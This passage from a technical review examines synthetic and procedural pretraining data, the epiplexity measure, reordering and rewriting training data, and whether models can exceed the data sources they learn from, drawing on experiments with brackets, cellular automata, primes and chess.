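The row for ordinary text is a control, and it shows that a few hundred extra training steps do not explain the gains. The benefit also lasted. On one corpus, a model warmed up on brackets scored higher after 63 billion tokens than the baseline did after 84 billion.

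Brackets did not always help. On the corpus used for the OLMo3 model, they made no difference at 3 billion parameters and lowered the score by 0.5 points at 1 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues could not explain why. When they removed all web text from another corpus, leaving only code and mathematics, the gain fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. At 7 billion parameters the gain averaged 0.6 points, though those models had also trained on less data for their size.

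The result for Set is the hardest to reconcile with earlier work, because Jiang and colleagues had found Set among the most helpful sources. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the successful warm-ups all teach a model to retrieve something from a particular earlier position, such as the bracket that opened a pair, while Set only requires a running record of the symbols seen so far. That doesn't explain why Set helped in the earlier study. The amount of warm-up data may matter, since Yamaguchi and colleagues used 500 steps of 2.1 million tokens each, about 500 times the 2.1 million tokens that had been enough for web text. Neither study tested this explanation.

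### PRECOCIAL: searching for a better program

People designed all of these generators by hand. Choosing programs at random is not a good substitute. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) found that, as compute increased, models trained on the output of random programs improved much more slowly on natural data than models trained with a learned generator.

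Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, instead had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrite a Python program repeatedly. The program prints streams of letters, digits, brackets and other symbols, and a check rejects English words. The search has ten rounds:

1. Claude writes a first program from a description of known kinds of procedural data and a 500-byte sample of the target data.
2. A small network with random weights trains on the program's output for 15,000 steps.
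3. A copy of the network trains on the target data for up to 10,000 steps. Its perplexity on held-out target data is the program's score.
4. Claude sees the program, its score and a little target data, and writes a new version.
5. The network continues training for 5,000 steps on the new program's output, and a copy goes through the test in step 3.
6. If the score is at least as good as the best so far, the search keeps the new program and the updated network. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version of both. Steps 4 to 6 then repeat.

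Continuing with one network reduces the synthetic training to 60,000 steps, compared with 150,000 if each of the ten candidates had its own network. It also makes the final networks hard to compare, because a search that accepts more programs trains its network for longer. Gu and colleagues therefore took the best program from each search and used it to train a fresh network for 60,000 steps, then trained that network for the usual 10,000 steps on the target data. They did the same for every alternative.

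After this matched training, the searched programs gave lower perplexity than all the other synthetic data on four collections of text and code. They beat a hand-written program with 28 kinds of sequence in 31 of 36 paired runs. But on one of the code collections, they were no better than skipping synthetic data. The advantage was mostly speed, since the lead over the alternative programs shrank from between 0.78 and 1.55 points of perplexity after 2,000 steps on the target data to between 0.06 and 0.14 after 20,000.

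The search does not seem to work by imitating the target data. Gu and colleagues repeated a search for Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, without showing Claude any of the puzzle data. The resulting networks solved 19.6% of the test problems, compared with 21.6% when Claude could see the data and 1.9% with the hand-written program. Programs found for Blocksworld also worked as well on language as programs found for language. The most likely explanation is that the networks learn general skills, such as tracking nested brackets.

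These results all come from tiny networks, mostly with 0.69 million parameters. The lead over the hand-written program, measured after 10,000 steps, shrank as the networks grew from 0.15 to 3.36 million parameters, so the results may not hold for models large enough to be useful.

### Epiplexity and the value of a program

Gu and colleagues also measured the epiplexity of 26 programs with the prequential estimate. For each program, they trained a fresh network for 5,000 steps, in a single pass over 40,000 new streams. The table leaves out the 12 programs optimized for puzzles and compares the epiplexity of the rest with perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedia articles. Without synthetic data, the perplexity was 5.595.

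| Source of the programs | Epiplexity (nats per token, summed over steps) | Final loss (nats per token) | WikiText-103 perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published procedural generators | 843 | 0.859 | 5.688 |
| Hand-written program | 1,115 | 0.986 | 5.466 |
| Random edits to Claude's first program | 1,380 | 0.974 | 5.471 |
| Claude's first program | 1,427 | 0.981 | 5.455 |
| Search, after the last round | 1,505 | 0.943 | 5.284 |
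| Search, after the sixth program | 1,579 | 0.990 | 5.296 |

Across all 26 programs, epiplexity (the area above the final loss) had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity, where −1 would mean that more epiplexity always went with lower perplexity. Epiplexity was therefore a fairly good guide to a program's value. The final loss on the synthetic data was no guide, since its correlation with perplexity was −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

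Epiplexity was less useful for comparing similar programs. In two of the three WikiText-103 searches, the best program after six candidates had more epiplexity than the final one, although the final programs gave lower perplexity on average. This is a mild failure, because the average difference was only 0.012. It is more worrying that Claude's first programs had 28% more epiplexity than the hand-written one but gave almost the same perplexity.

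The correlation also doesn't show that epiplexity caused the improvement. Claude wrote most of the programs from the same instructions, and the search kept those that helped with a target task. New kinds of sequence could have raised epiplexity and separately improved performance. The measurement also doesn't quite match the training, because the network used for the measurement saw every stream once, while the networks in the comparison made about 240 passes through the same 2,000 streams (60,000 steps at eight streams per step).

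Epiplexity is useful to a trainer mainly because measuring it took 5,000 training steps per program, compared with 70,000 for the full test. A trainer could use it to discard weak kinds of generator early, but would still need the full test to choose between two versions of the same program.

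## Reordering and reformatting the same data

A trainer with no new data can still reorder or reformat existing data. For example, they can put the final position at the start or end of a chess game's record, or turn a web page into a list of questions and answers. Reordering is a cleaner test than reformatting of whether presentation matters, because it keeps exactly the same symbols.

### Why the order should not matter

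The symmetry of information, H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y), follows from the chain rule of probability, because P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y) both equal P(x, y).

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written as A × B = CD. From left to right, A and B each have nine equally likely values and cost ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The product then costs nothing. From right to left, the string 3 × 4 = 12 costs the same total, but the cost falls on different digits:

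| Digit, from the right | What the reader can infer | Surprisal (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12 of the 81 products end in 2 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 4 of those 12 products equal 12 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1 of those 4 has B = 4 | 1.39 |
| 3 | only A = 3 is left | 0 |

Both orders come to about 4.39 nats. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to long texts, whose entropy per token is the same backwards as forwards.

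The totals match only for a reader who can work out everything that the earlier symbols imply. This is easy for a times table. With two large primes and their product, the reader only has to multiply if the primes come first, but has to factor the product if it comes first, which may be infeasible.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this on 100 million strings, each containing two primes below 100,000 and their product. They trained one copy of GPT-2 to read the strings forwards and another to read them backwards. The table compares the two models' losses, in nats, with those of an ideal reader.

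| Part of the string | Ideal, forwards | Model, forwards | Ideal, backwards | Model, backwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller prime | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Larger prime | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| Total | about 17.6 | about 22.2 | about 17.6 | about 30.0 |

The forward model learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The backward model got less than one bit about the larger prime from the product. Once it had seen that prime, it could find the smaller one almost perfectly, since this only takes division.

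This result is about what a particular network learned. An ordinary program could factor these products almost instantly by trying each of the 9,592 primes below 100,000.

### Theorem 13: a gap between the two orders

Finzi and colleagues prove that such a gap exists for every fast program, if one-way permutations exist. A one-way permutation f is a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings onto themselves, with no two going to the same place. Let X be a uniformly random n-bit string and let Y = f(X). Then

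H_Poly(Y) + H_Poly(X|Y) > H_Poly(X) + H_Poly(Y|X) + ω(log n)

where ω(log n) stands for a quantity that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log n. The proof takes the terms in turn:

1. X is uniform, and so is Y, because f only rearranges the strings. Each therefore has a time-bounded entropy of n bits, give or take a constant, and the two nearly cancel.
2. Given X, a short program can compute f(X) and assign it a probability of 1. H_Poly(Y|X) is therefore at most a constant.
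3. Given Y, let φ(Y) be the probability that the best fast model assigns to the correct X. The definition requires models to generate samples as well as compute probabilities, so an attacker could run this model once and recover X with probability φ(Y).
4. Because f is one-way, the attacker's average success rate eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every c. The average surprisal of X is at least the logarithm of 1 over that rate, by Jensen's inequality, so it exceeds c log n.

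As with Theorem 10, the guarantee is weak because the assumption is weak. If no fast attack on f succeeded with probability above 2^(−n/2), the same proof would give a gap of n/2 bits. The theorem also covers only time-bounded entropy, so it shows that one order is harder to predict, but not that a learner would extract more structure from it.

A corollary concerns a fast model that can predict the pair in either order. Suppose its forward predictions, P(x) and P(f(x)|x), are each within ε bits of ideal on average. Then for every c and all large enough n, there is at least one x for which

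P(x) P(f(x)|x) > nᶜ 2^(−2ε) · P(f(x)) P(x|f(x))

Bayes' theorem requires P(x)P(f(x) | x) to equal P(f(x))P(x | f(x)). A model that fits the forward direction perfectly gives x a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and then gives f(x) a probability of 1. To get the same product in the other order, it would have to give x a probability of 1 after seeing f(x), which would mean inverting f. More training can't remove this inconsistency unless the model learns to do that.

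Language models are also inconsistent about facts that are easy to invert. A model trained on sentences that give a person's name and then a description often can't produce the name from the description, a failure called the reversal curse. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) attributes it to the training objective, which only rewards the model for predicting tokens in one order. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examines training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model fill them in. These methods reduce the problem, but with one of them, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% when training never hid the first item in the fact. Even when the models could answer in both directions, they seemed to store the two directions as separate entries, so the reversed fact was apparently something more to learn.

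### Running rule 30 backwards

Finzi and colleagues tested the asymmetry on rule 30, a cellular automaton rule that looks chaotic. They ran it for eight steps on rows of various sizes with the ends joined, and trained transformers to predict the starting and final rows in either order. The loss reached the Shannon entropy when the starting row came first, but stayed above it when the final row came first. They also wrote one step of such a rule in RASP-L, a small programming language for operations that transformers can carry out, as evidence that a transformer can compute the forward direction.

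This version of rule 30 is easy to invert, although they describe the rule as believed to be one-way. Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. Given the new row and two adjacent cells of the old row, one can therefore work out the next cell to the left, and continue all the way round. The first two cells have only four possible combinations of values, so a row has at most four predecessors. Going back eight steps gives at most 4⁸ = 65,536 starting rows, however long the row is.

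A fairly short program could therefore list every possible starting row and give each the correct probability, which would close the gap. Rule 30 is also not a permutation, since a row of all 0s and a row of all 1s both become all 0s. So the experiment does not illustrate Theorem 13 very well. Like the experiment with primes, it shows that a transformer can learn a computation in one direction and fail to learn its inverse, even when a good algorithm for the inverse exists. This may matter more to a trainer than the theorem does, because a trainer has to use the learner they have.

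### Reading text backwards

In 1951, Claude Shannon compared how well people predict text forward and backward. They found it much harder to guess the previous letter than the next one, but they scored only slightly worse when guessing backward.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found a similar small difference in language models. With 405 million parameters, the loss in English was 2.880 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards, an increase of 0.76%, compared with 2.65% in French. Loss was also lower forwards in the other six languages of their main comparison. The gap grew with context length and was close to zero in the smallest models. In English, a model with 4.9 million parameters did slightly better backwards. Rebuilding the tokenizer from reversed text made no real difference.

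Papadopoulos and colleagues' explanation is that an operation whose outputs each depend on few inputs often has an inverse whose outputs depend on many. For example, let y₁ = x₁, and let each later bit yₖ be 1 when exactly one of xₖ₋₁ and xₖ is 1. Each y depends on at most two x's, but recovering x₁₀ from the y's alone requires all of y₁ to y₁₀. They suggest that people shape language to be easy to learn in the direction they use it, which tends to make the reverse harder. They demonstrated this mechanism on artificial bit strings, so it remains a hypothesis for real languages.

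Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that earlier comparisons were flawed. Some left out the token that marks the start of a text, so the two directions omitted different tokens from the total. Others retrained the tokenizer on reversed text. They also object that the experiment with primes reversed the logic of the task instead of the tokens, although according to the experiment's own description, the backward model read the same strings from the end.

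Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison of forward and backward training with 27 GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience papers, using the same tokens in every order. The forward models still had slightly lower perplexity than the backward ones, and the gap grew as model size increased from 124 million to 774 million parameters. Models trained on a fixed scrambled order did far worse. An ideal learner would have got the same perplexity from all three orders. The forward and backward models did not differ significantly on a test of telling real research abstracts from subtly altered ones. The scrambled models couldn't be given this test, so the experiment doesn't show whether they learned anything useful.

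The gap persists in larger models. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 2 and 8 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, and the loss was 2.1–2.4% higher for the backward models than for the forward ones. In all three pairs of models, the backward model did better on the same four of 11 multiple-choice tests and worse on the other seven. At 8 billion parameters, the backward model scored 31.7% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 25.0% for the forward model. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the backward model scored 49.2%, compared with 71.6% for the forward model.

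The four wins are hard to interpret because the two kinds of model chose answers by different rules. The forward models chose the most probable answer given the question, after adjusting for length, while the backward models chose the answer that made the question most probable. The backward method avoids penalizing an answer just because its wording is unusual, so it might help even if the model had learned nothing extra. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

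These studies mostly compare final losses, which correspond to time-bounded entropy. A higher loss on reversed text doesn't show that it has more epiplexity, because a learner could also do worse by learning less.

### Chess: moves first or board first

Finzi and colleagues measured both quantities for the Lichess chess games. They wrote each game in two ways:

- **Moves first:** the list of moves, then the final board.
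- **Board first:** the final board, then the list of moves that led to it.

The board is recorded in FEN, a standard chess notation that lists the pieces row by row. When the moves come first, a model can work out the board by tracking the pieces through each move, which is tedious but straightforward. When the board comes first, the model has to predict a position without having seen the game, then infer a plausible game that ends there.

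They trained models of 1 million to 160 million parameters on each version and used the requential estimate, as in their comparison of chess with text and images. At larger compute budgets, the board-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. The differences disappeared at small budgets, probably because small models learn only surface patterns that both versions share.

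A trainer who compared the two by loss would prefer the moves-first version. To see which version was more useful for other tasks, Finzi and colleagues took a 10-million-parameter model trained on each and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on 50,000 examples of each of two tasks:

- **Puzzles:** given the moves so far, find the best continuation. They used only puzzles with a difficulty rating above 2,000.
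- **Position evaluation:** given a board, say which of nine ranges contains the score from Stockfish, a strong chess program. The ranges run from a disadvantage of at least eight pawns to an advantage of at least eight.

The two models were about equally accurate on puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly better at evaluating positions. Finzi and colleagues conclude that inferring the moves forced this model to develop a richer representation of the board, which it could then reuse.

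Some of the moves-first model's disadvantage may also come from the unfamiliar format of the evaluation tasks. Each evaluation example begins with a board and asks the model to predict something from it. The board-first training data also begins with a board, but the moves-first data ends with one, so the moves-first model had never had to use a complete board to predict anything. Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples may not have been enough to overcome this.

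The puzzle results are some evidence against a pure format effect. Puzzles give moves without a board first, so they look more like the moves-first data, yet the moves-first model did no better on them. Perhaps the board-first model's better understanding made up for the less familiar format. But both models had seen billions of tokens of games, so the puzzle format may not have mattered much.

One way to separate these explanations would be to train a third model on games whose moves are each preceded by the final board of a different game. The layout would match the board-first data, but the board would give almost no information about the moves. If this model evaluated positions just as well after fine-tuning, familiarity with the layout would be enough to explain the result. Another check would be to present the evaluation positions as lists of moves.

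The experiment demonstrates that reordering can make data both harder to predict and more useful for a later task. It compares only two orders of one dataset on two tasks, so it can't establish a general relationship between epiplexity and transfer. It also doesn't imply that trainers should choose the order with the highest loss, since a fixed scramble also raises the loss and encrypting the games would too.

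### Rewriting web pages

For ordinary text, trainers have tried more ambitious changes than reordering, usually by having a language model rewrite each page. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studies rewriting pages into clear, Wikipedia-style prose and into conversational questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares eight existing rewriting instructions with four new teaching formats, which break a page into separate pieces that a reader could look up.

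*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that rewriting good sources works better than rewriting poor ones, even though this repeats some of the same knowledge. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), which tested Portuguese text with two model sizes on 44 tasks, similarly found that rewriting helped most when the source text was already well curated. Rewriting sometimes slightly lowered scores on general knowledge, possibly because it distorted facts.

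None of this isolates the effect of format. A language model that rewrites a page may add facts from its own training, drop passages or correct errors, whereas a program that moves a chessboard from the end of a record to the beginning adds no knowledge. Rewriting also increases the number of distinct tokens. The Portuguese study lists as missing a control that would expand the original text to the same number of unique tokens without rewriting it.

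*BeyondWeb* avoids the rewriting problem in one experiment by using conversational pages that already existed on the web. Performance improved when their share of the training data was increased, with the number of tokens and the quality of the data held constant. But conversational pages probably cover different subjects from other pages, so content may have changed along with style. The paper's explanation is that conversational text is closer than other web text to what models encounter in use. That would be a benefit of matching the format of the task, like the possible layout effect in chess. It is useful to someone building a chatbot, but does not require the data to contain more structure.

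*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) is the closest attempt to separate the effects of different formats. It uses web pages rewritten as FAQs, mathematics problems, tables or tutorials. The formats do look different. In a sample of 6,000 documents of each kind, 84% of lines in the natural text were prose, while 59% of lines in the table versions belonged to tables.

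The experiment trained some models with only one style of rewriting and others with every style except that one, at ten proportions of rewritten text. It scored them by their loss in bits per byte on the Paloma benchmark. At all ten proportions, models that received only FAQs did worse than models that received the other three styles, by an average of 0.0226 bits per byte. For the mathematics style, the average difference was 0.0032, and the single style did worse at seven of the ten proportions.

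Single styles may have done worse than the mixture of three because they are less varied. But variety alone doesn't easily explain why the difference was seven times as large for FAQs as for mathematics, so the choice of style probably matters too. The comparison still doesn't hold content fixed, because the language model may preserve more of a page in one style than in another, and counting prose and table lines can't reveal this. A stricter test would use a program that converts text from one format to another and can recover the original exactly. Any difference between models trained on the two versions would then have to come from the format.

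## Why predicting data can take more than producing it

Reordering or rewriting data affects how easily a model learns from it. In the standard account of likelihood training, the best possible result is the distribution that generated the data. Maximizing the likelihood, the probability the model gives to the data, is the same as minimizing the loss. The expected loss is the entropy of the source plus the KL divergence between the source and the model, so it is lowest when the two match.

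Finzi and colleagues agree that the loss is lowest when the model matches its source, but they think the prevailing view is wrong about learners with limited computation. On that view, a model cannot learn a property or function that was absent from the generating process, and a simple process needs only a simple model. For such a learner, they also reject a conclusion one could draw from this view, that models pretrained on human data cannot surpass human intelligence.

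### Sampling and evaluating

The source determines the best probabilities, but not the length of the program that computes them. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which a murder mystery names the criminal near the end. To predict the name, a model must infer it from the evidence. The author didn't need to make that inference, because they could choose the murderer first and then invent the clues.

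The murderer here is a latent variable, something that shaped the text but does not appear in it until the end. If z stands for the latent variable and x for the data, then

P(x) = Σ over z of P(z) P(x|z)

A program can sample from this distribution by picking one z and producing x from it. To compute the probability of a given x, a program has to add up the contributions of every z that could have produced x. With a 100-bit z, the sum could have about 10³⁰ terms. A faster program needs a way to infer the likely values of z from x, which the sampler never does.

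This also happens in models that don't predict one token at a time. A variational autoencoder, for example, has a decoder that turns latent variables into data and an encoder that estimates the latent variables behind a given data point. The encoder helps estimate likelihoods during training, but generating samples requires only the decoder.

Computer scientists have studied the difference since at least the 1990s. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, introduced a theory of learning distributions from samples. The learner produces either a generator, which draws new samples, or an evaluator, which computes probabilities. Naor, in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, reports that they found a case where learning a generator is feasible but learning an evaluator is not. He then shows that the opposite can also happen, so prediction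 isn't always harder. The definition of epiplexity requires a program that can both draw samples and compute probabilities.

A gap between sampling and evaluating gives a learner structure to learn only if inferring the hidden information is feasible and takes a longer program than sampling does. Pseudorandom data, for example, have such a gap but are just noise to a learner with limited compute.

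### Two experiments with hidden information

Finzi and colleagues built two tasks of this kind. In both, a program draws a random input Z, computes f(Z), and deletes h parts of Z. The model receives the rest of Z and must predict f(Z).

In the harder task, Z is a row of 32 random cells, and f runs the cellular automaton rule 30 for four steps. The program deletes the first h cells, with h between 0 and 5. Finzi and colleagues trained three-layer transformers for 20,000 steps and counted the loss only on the final row.

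The loss converged to h bits per row, which is the best possible result, since the hidden cells are random and each contributes one bit. Suppose two cells are hidden, so there are four candidates for the starting row. A model could run all four forwards and compare them with the final row as its cells appear:

1. At the first cell where the candidates differ, three of them give a 1 and one gives a 0. The model predicts 1 with a probability of 3/4. The cell is 1, which costs 0.415 bits and eliminates one candidate.
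2. At the next such cell, two of the remaining candidates give a 1 and one gives a 0. The cell is 0, which costs 1.585 bits and leaves a single candidate.
3. The model can now predict the rest of the row with certainty. The total is 2 bits.

The compute needed for the loss to converge grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues say this fits a strategy of trying all 2ʰ candidates, although the loss curves alone cannot show that the networks do this. Measured epiplexity also rose with h.

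Rule 30 is easy to run backwards once two adjacent cells of the earlier row are known. The visible cells determine enough of every intermediate row to start this process, so a short program can step back from the final row to the hidden cells. With five hidden cells, it could also try all 32 possibilities. A search over ordinary programs would therefore find a predictor only slightly longer than the generator, so the large increase in epiplexity is a finding about transformers trained in this way.

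The easier task uses Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Z is a random table with one row of probabilities for each of the eight symbols. The program always hides the same h rows, and f generates a sequence of 512 symbols from the full table.

A model can look up the probabilities in a visible row, but it has to estimate those in a hidden row from the sequence so far. Suppose the row for B is hidden, and B has appeared 50 times, followed by A 30 times. If all possible rows were equally likely to begin with, the best estimate of the probability that A comes next after B is (30 + 1)/(50 + 8), or about 53%.

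| Hidden rows | What the best model does | Measured epiplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | looks up every row | lower |
| Some but not all | looks up the visible rows and estimates the others | higher |
| All eight | estimates every row | lower |

When some of the rows were hidden, the final loss matched the theoretical value for a model that uses both methods. The loss curve suggests that the transformer first learned to look up the visible rows, while using little more than overall symbol frequencies for the hidden ones, and later learned to estimate each hidden row from the transitions it had seen.

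This is the cleaner of the two results. The model has to learn to estimate probabilities from a sequence, which the generating program never does. The result is also hard to explain as an effect of noise, because epiplexity is highest when only some of the eight rows are hidden, even though hiding all of them leaves the model with the least information. In ordinary code, though, estimating the probabilities takes only a few lines that count transitions.

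### How large the surplus can be

Finzi and colleagues would like to show that the surplus has no fixed limit. They state the opposite claim as a "Limited Epiplexity Increase Property". It holds if there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every program G that turns k random bits into n bits of data within time T₁,

S_T₂(G(U_k)) ≤ |G| + c₁ whenever T₂(n) > T₁(k) + c₂

In words, a predictor with slightly more time than the generator would never need a program more than c₁ bits longer than the generator's. Finzi and colleagues think such constants probably don't exist, but they have not proved it.

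Their reason is that efficient ways to infer hidden information seem to differ from problem to problem. If one short, fast method worked for everything, a predictor could combine it with any generator, adding only a fixed amount of code. Kolmogorov complexity allows this because it sets no time limit, so a short program can invert any function by trying all the inputs. With a time limit, each problem may need its own faster method.

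The two experiments cannot disprove the property, because that would take a family of problems whose surplus grows without limit. Theorem 10 does not disprove it either. It guarantees that data with epiplexity of order log n exist, but the program that generates those data contains a secret key far longer than that.

Even when the standard view is right that the generating program is the best answer, likelihood training may not find it or come close. *The program is still there* (2026) shows that if one-way functions exist, there are N-bit strings that a fast program of about √N bits can print, but for which no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For a million-bit string, those lengths would be about 1,000 and 500,000 bits.

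### Emergence

Sometimes nothing is hidden, and prediction is hard only because the process runs for a long time. John Conway's Game of Life is the usual example. It uses a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, each with eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three.

These rules produce recognizable objects. Blocks stay where they are, blinkers alternate between two shapes, and glider guns repeatedly produce gliders. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict that a glider on an otherwise empty board will be 1,000 cells further along after 4,000 steps, without simulating each step.

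An observer with enough time can use a very short program that applies the rules 4,000 times. An observer with less time has to recognize the objects and know their speeds and what happens when they collide. That takes a longer program, so the same data have higher epiplexity for the second observer.

Finzi and colleagues turn this into a definition of emergence. Let Φ be one step of a process on n-bit states, and let Φᵏ be k steps. Take two time limits, with T₁ growing more slowly than T₂. The process is "epiplexity-emergent" if, for some choice of k that depends on n,

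S_T₁(Φ(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φ(X) | X) = Θ(1)

S_T₁(Φᵏ(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φᵏ(X) | X) = ω(1)

Both observers also know n and k. Under the first condition, the difference in epiplexity for a single step stays bounded as n increases. Under the second, the difference for many steps grows without limit. In the Game of Life, a larger board has room for more kinds of objects, so the observer with less time would need a longer list of them as the board grows. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition. They expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rules can destroy the behaviour.

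### More compute, less structure

One test of the idea used rule 54, which produces moving patterns in a row of cells. Some transformers predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others predicted intermediate rows first, in 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages. To make the comparison fair, the extra rows counted towards both the compute budget and the length of the code.

With 2, 4 or 8 stages, the models did no better than with direct prediction. With 16 stages they did worse at small budgets, but beyond a certain budget they suddenly achieved a much shorter total code. Measured epiplexity, which had been rising with compute, dropped abruptly at the same point.

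The number of stages matters because with fewer stages, each prediction depends on more cells. With 16 stages, each stage covers four steps, so a cell depends on nine cells of the previous stage. With eight stages, it depends on 17 cells, and a direct prediction over 64 steps depends on the whole row. Finzi and colleagues think the 16-stage models probably learned to simulate the rule, and the direct models had to learn about the moving patterns and their collisions. They infer this from the code lengths and did not examine what the networks compute.

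Unlike the direct models, the models with stages were also trained on intermediate rows. The definition allows this because it concerns the best program, however it is found. But a trainer who had only the first and last rows could not have trained these models, and might not have found the simple rule even with more compute. The experiment also used only one row length, so it cannot show that the difference grows without limit, as the definition requires.

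Finzi and colleagues consider such a drop unusual. With natural data, they expect more compute to reveal more structure, because realistic compute budgets are too small for the equivalent of simulating the rule.

### Chess and chaos

In chess, the equivalent of simulating the rule is minimax, an exhaustive search that gives perfect play and assumes both players always choose their best move. Its program is short but takes exponential time to run, whereas AlphaZero relies on a network with tens of millions of parameters.

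Finzi and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's training created the information in its network. This conclusion depends a good deal on the compute budget. Thousands of hours on specialized chips are too few to run minimax but enough to repeat AlphaZero's training. With that budget, the training program is a short description of good play, because it can rebuild the network from the rules. A program needs to contain the trained network only if its budget is too small to repeat the training.

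AlphaZero is a better example of emergence than of likelihood training, because it improved by using search and the results of its own games instead of fitting a fixed dataset. Its success shows that simple rules can produce a lot of useful structure, but it does not show that a model trained to predict someone else's games would learn the same structure.

The blog post by kothasuhas suggests that something similar is true of the theorems Lean accepts. With limited time, a good model of these theorems would probably be longer than the short program that lists them all, because it would store the most common structures.

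Finzi and colleagues also consider the Lorenz system, which consists of three short equations. The system is chaotic, so small differences in the starting point grow exponentially. They trained a language model to predict the system's state far enough ahead for a small error to grow about ten trillion-fold. They gave the model the starting point to 10 bits of precision, but its loss and estimated epiplexity were almost the same as those of a model trained without it.

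The model still learned roughly how often the system visits each part of the butterfly. The butterfly shape isn't obvious from the equations, and people discovered it by running simulations. Finzi and colleagues say that describing it may take a limited observer more bits than describing the equations, but they did not measure this.

### Whether the distribution is still only matched

All of these experiments are consistent with the standard view. In each one, the true distribution still has the lowest possible loss. The extra structure is in the program that computes the probabilities. A perfect model for the Markov chain task would generate exactly the same kind of sequences as the original generator.

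This reply is correct about the model's samples, but "merely matching the distribution" is a misleading description of what the model has to learn, which is what matters for choosing data. The true distribution determines the probability of each suspect given the clues, even if the author never calculated it. A model that matches the distribution has to be able to calculate that probability, so someone can use the model to solve mysteries as well as to write them.

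A model with a longer program than the source of its data doesn't necessarily produce better ordinary output than that source. It could learn a great deal about detective work and still write mediocre mysteries, because the mysteries in its training data are mediocre.

### Models that exceed their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model can outperform the people it learned from. They trained transformers with about 50 million parameters on chess games from Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the moves as text, without a board or the rules.

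The result depended on the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable move. At a temperature of 1, a model plays moves with the probabilities it has learned, and close to 0 it nearly always plays the most probable one. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from.

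This is probably because low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose every player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and makes each of six mistakes 10% of the time. A model that matches the players also finds the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays the most common move finds it every time.

Lower temperature helped most in a small number of positions, as expected if it removed occasional blunders. It cannot help when most players make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because games by players rated up to 1500 are less varied, and they found that these players' moves in common positions were somewhat less varied.

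The study supports the defender on one point. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each example is equally likely to come from any of the experts, a model that matches their distribution exactly cannot beat the best of them, because its average score is the average of theirs. The chess models exceeded their sources only when the researchers altered the learned distribution after training. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

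The proof fails if experts write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If the specialist wrote 80% of the training answers in each field, a model that matches the data exactly scores

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

This beats both of them without changing the temperature. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "skill selection" and the majority vote "skill denoising" in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They prove that, with two experts, selection is possible only if each expert is, on balance, more strongly represented where that expert is better.

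They tested both on a network of invented facts, so that a pretrained model could not already know the answers. A model trained on data from 100 simulated experts, who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's. When experts wrote mostly about their own areas, models reached almost perfect accuracy, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

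A third route, "skill generalization", goes beyond what any one expert knew. Each question combined two facts, such as a person's birthplace and the country that contains it, and no expert knew both. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Accuracy rose to 37% when the training data stated the individual facts in more varied ways, and to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. Writing out the step makes the task much easier because the model then only has to recall two facts it has already seen.

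Models can also fall well short of the people they imitate. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model rated about 1890, and versions of it tuned to the games of individual players, including the grandmasters Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura. The version tuned to So was rated 1910, and the one tuned to Nakamura was slightly weaker than the original, so imitating stronger players added no real strength. But this was not a strict test, because the researchers chose among training recipes that kept the rating within 75 points of the original.

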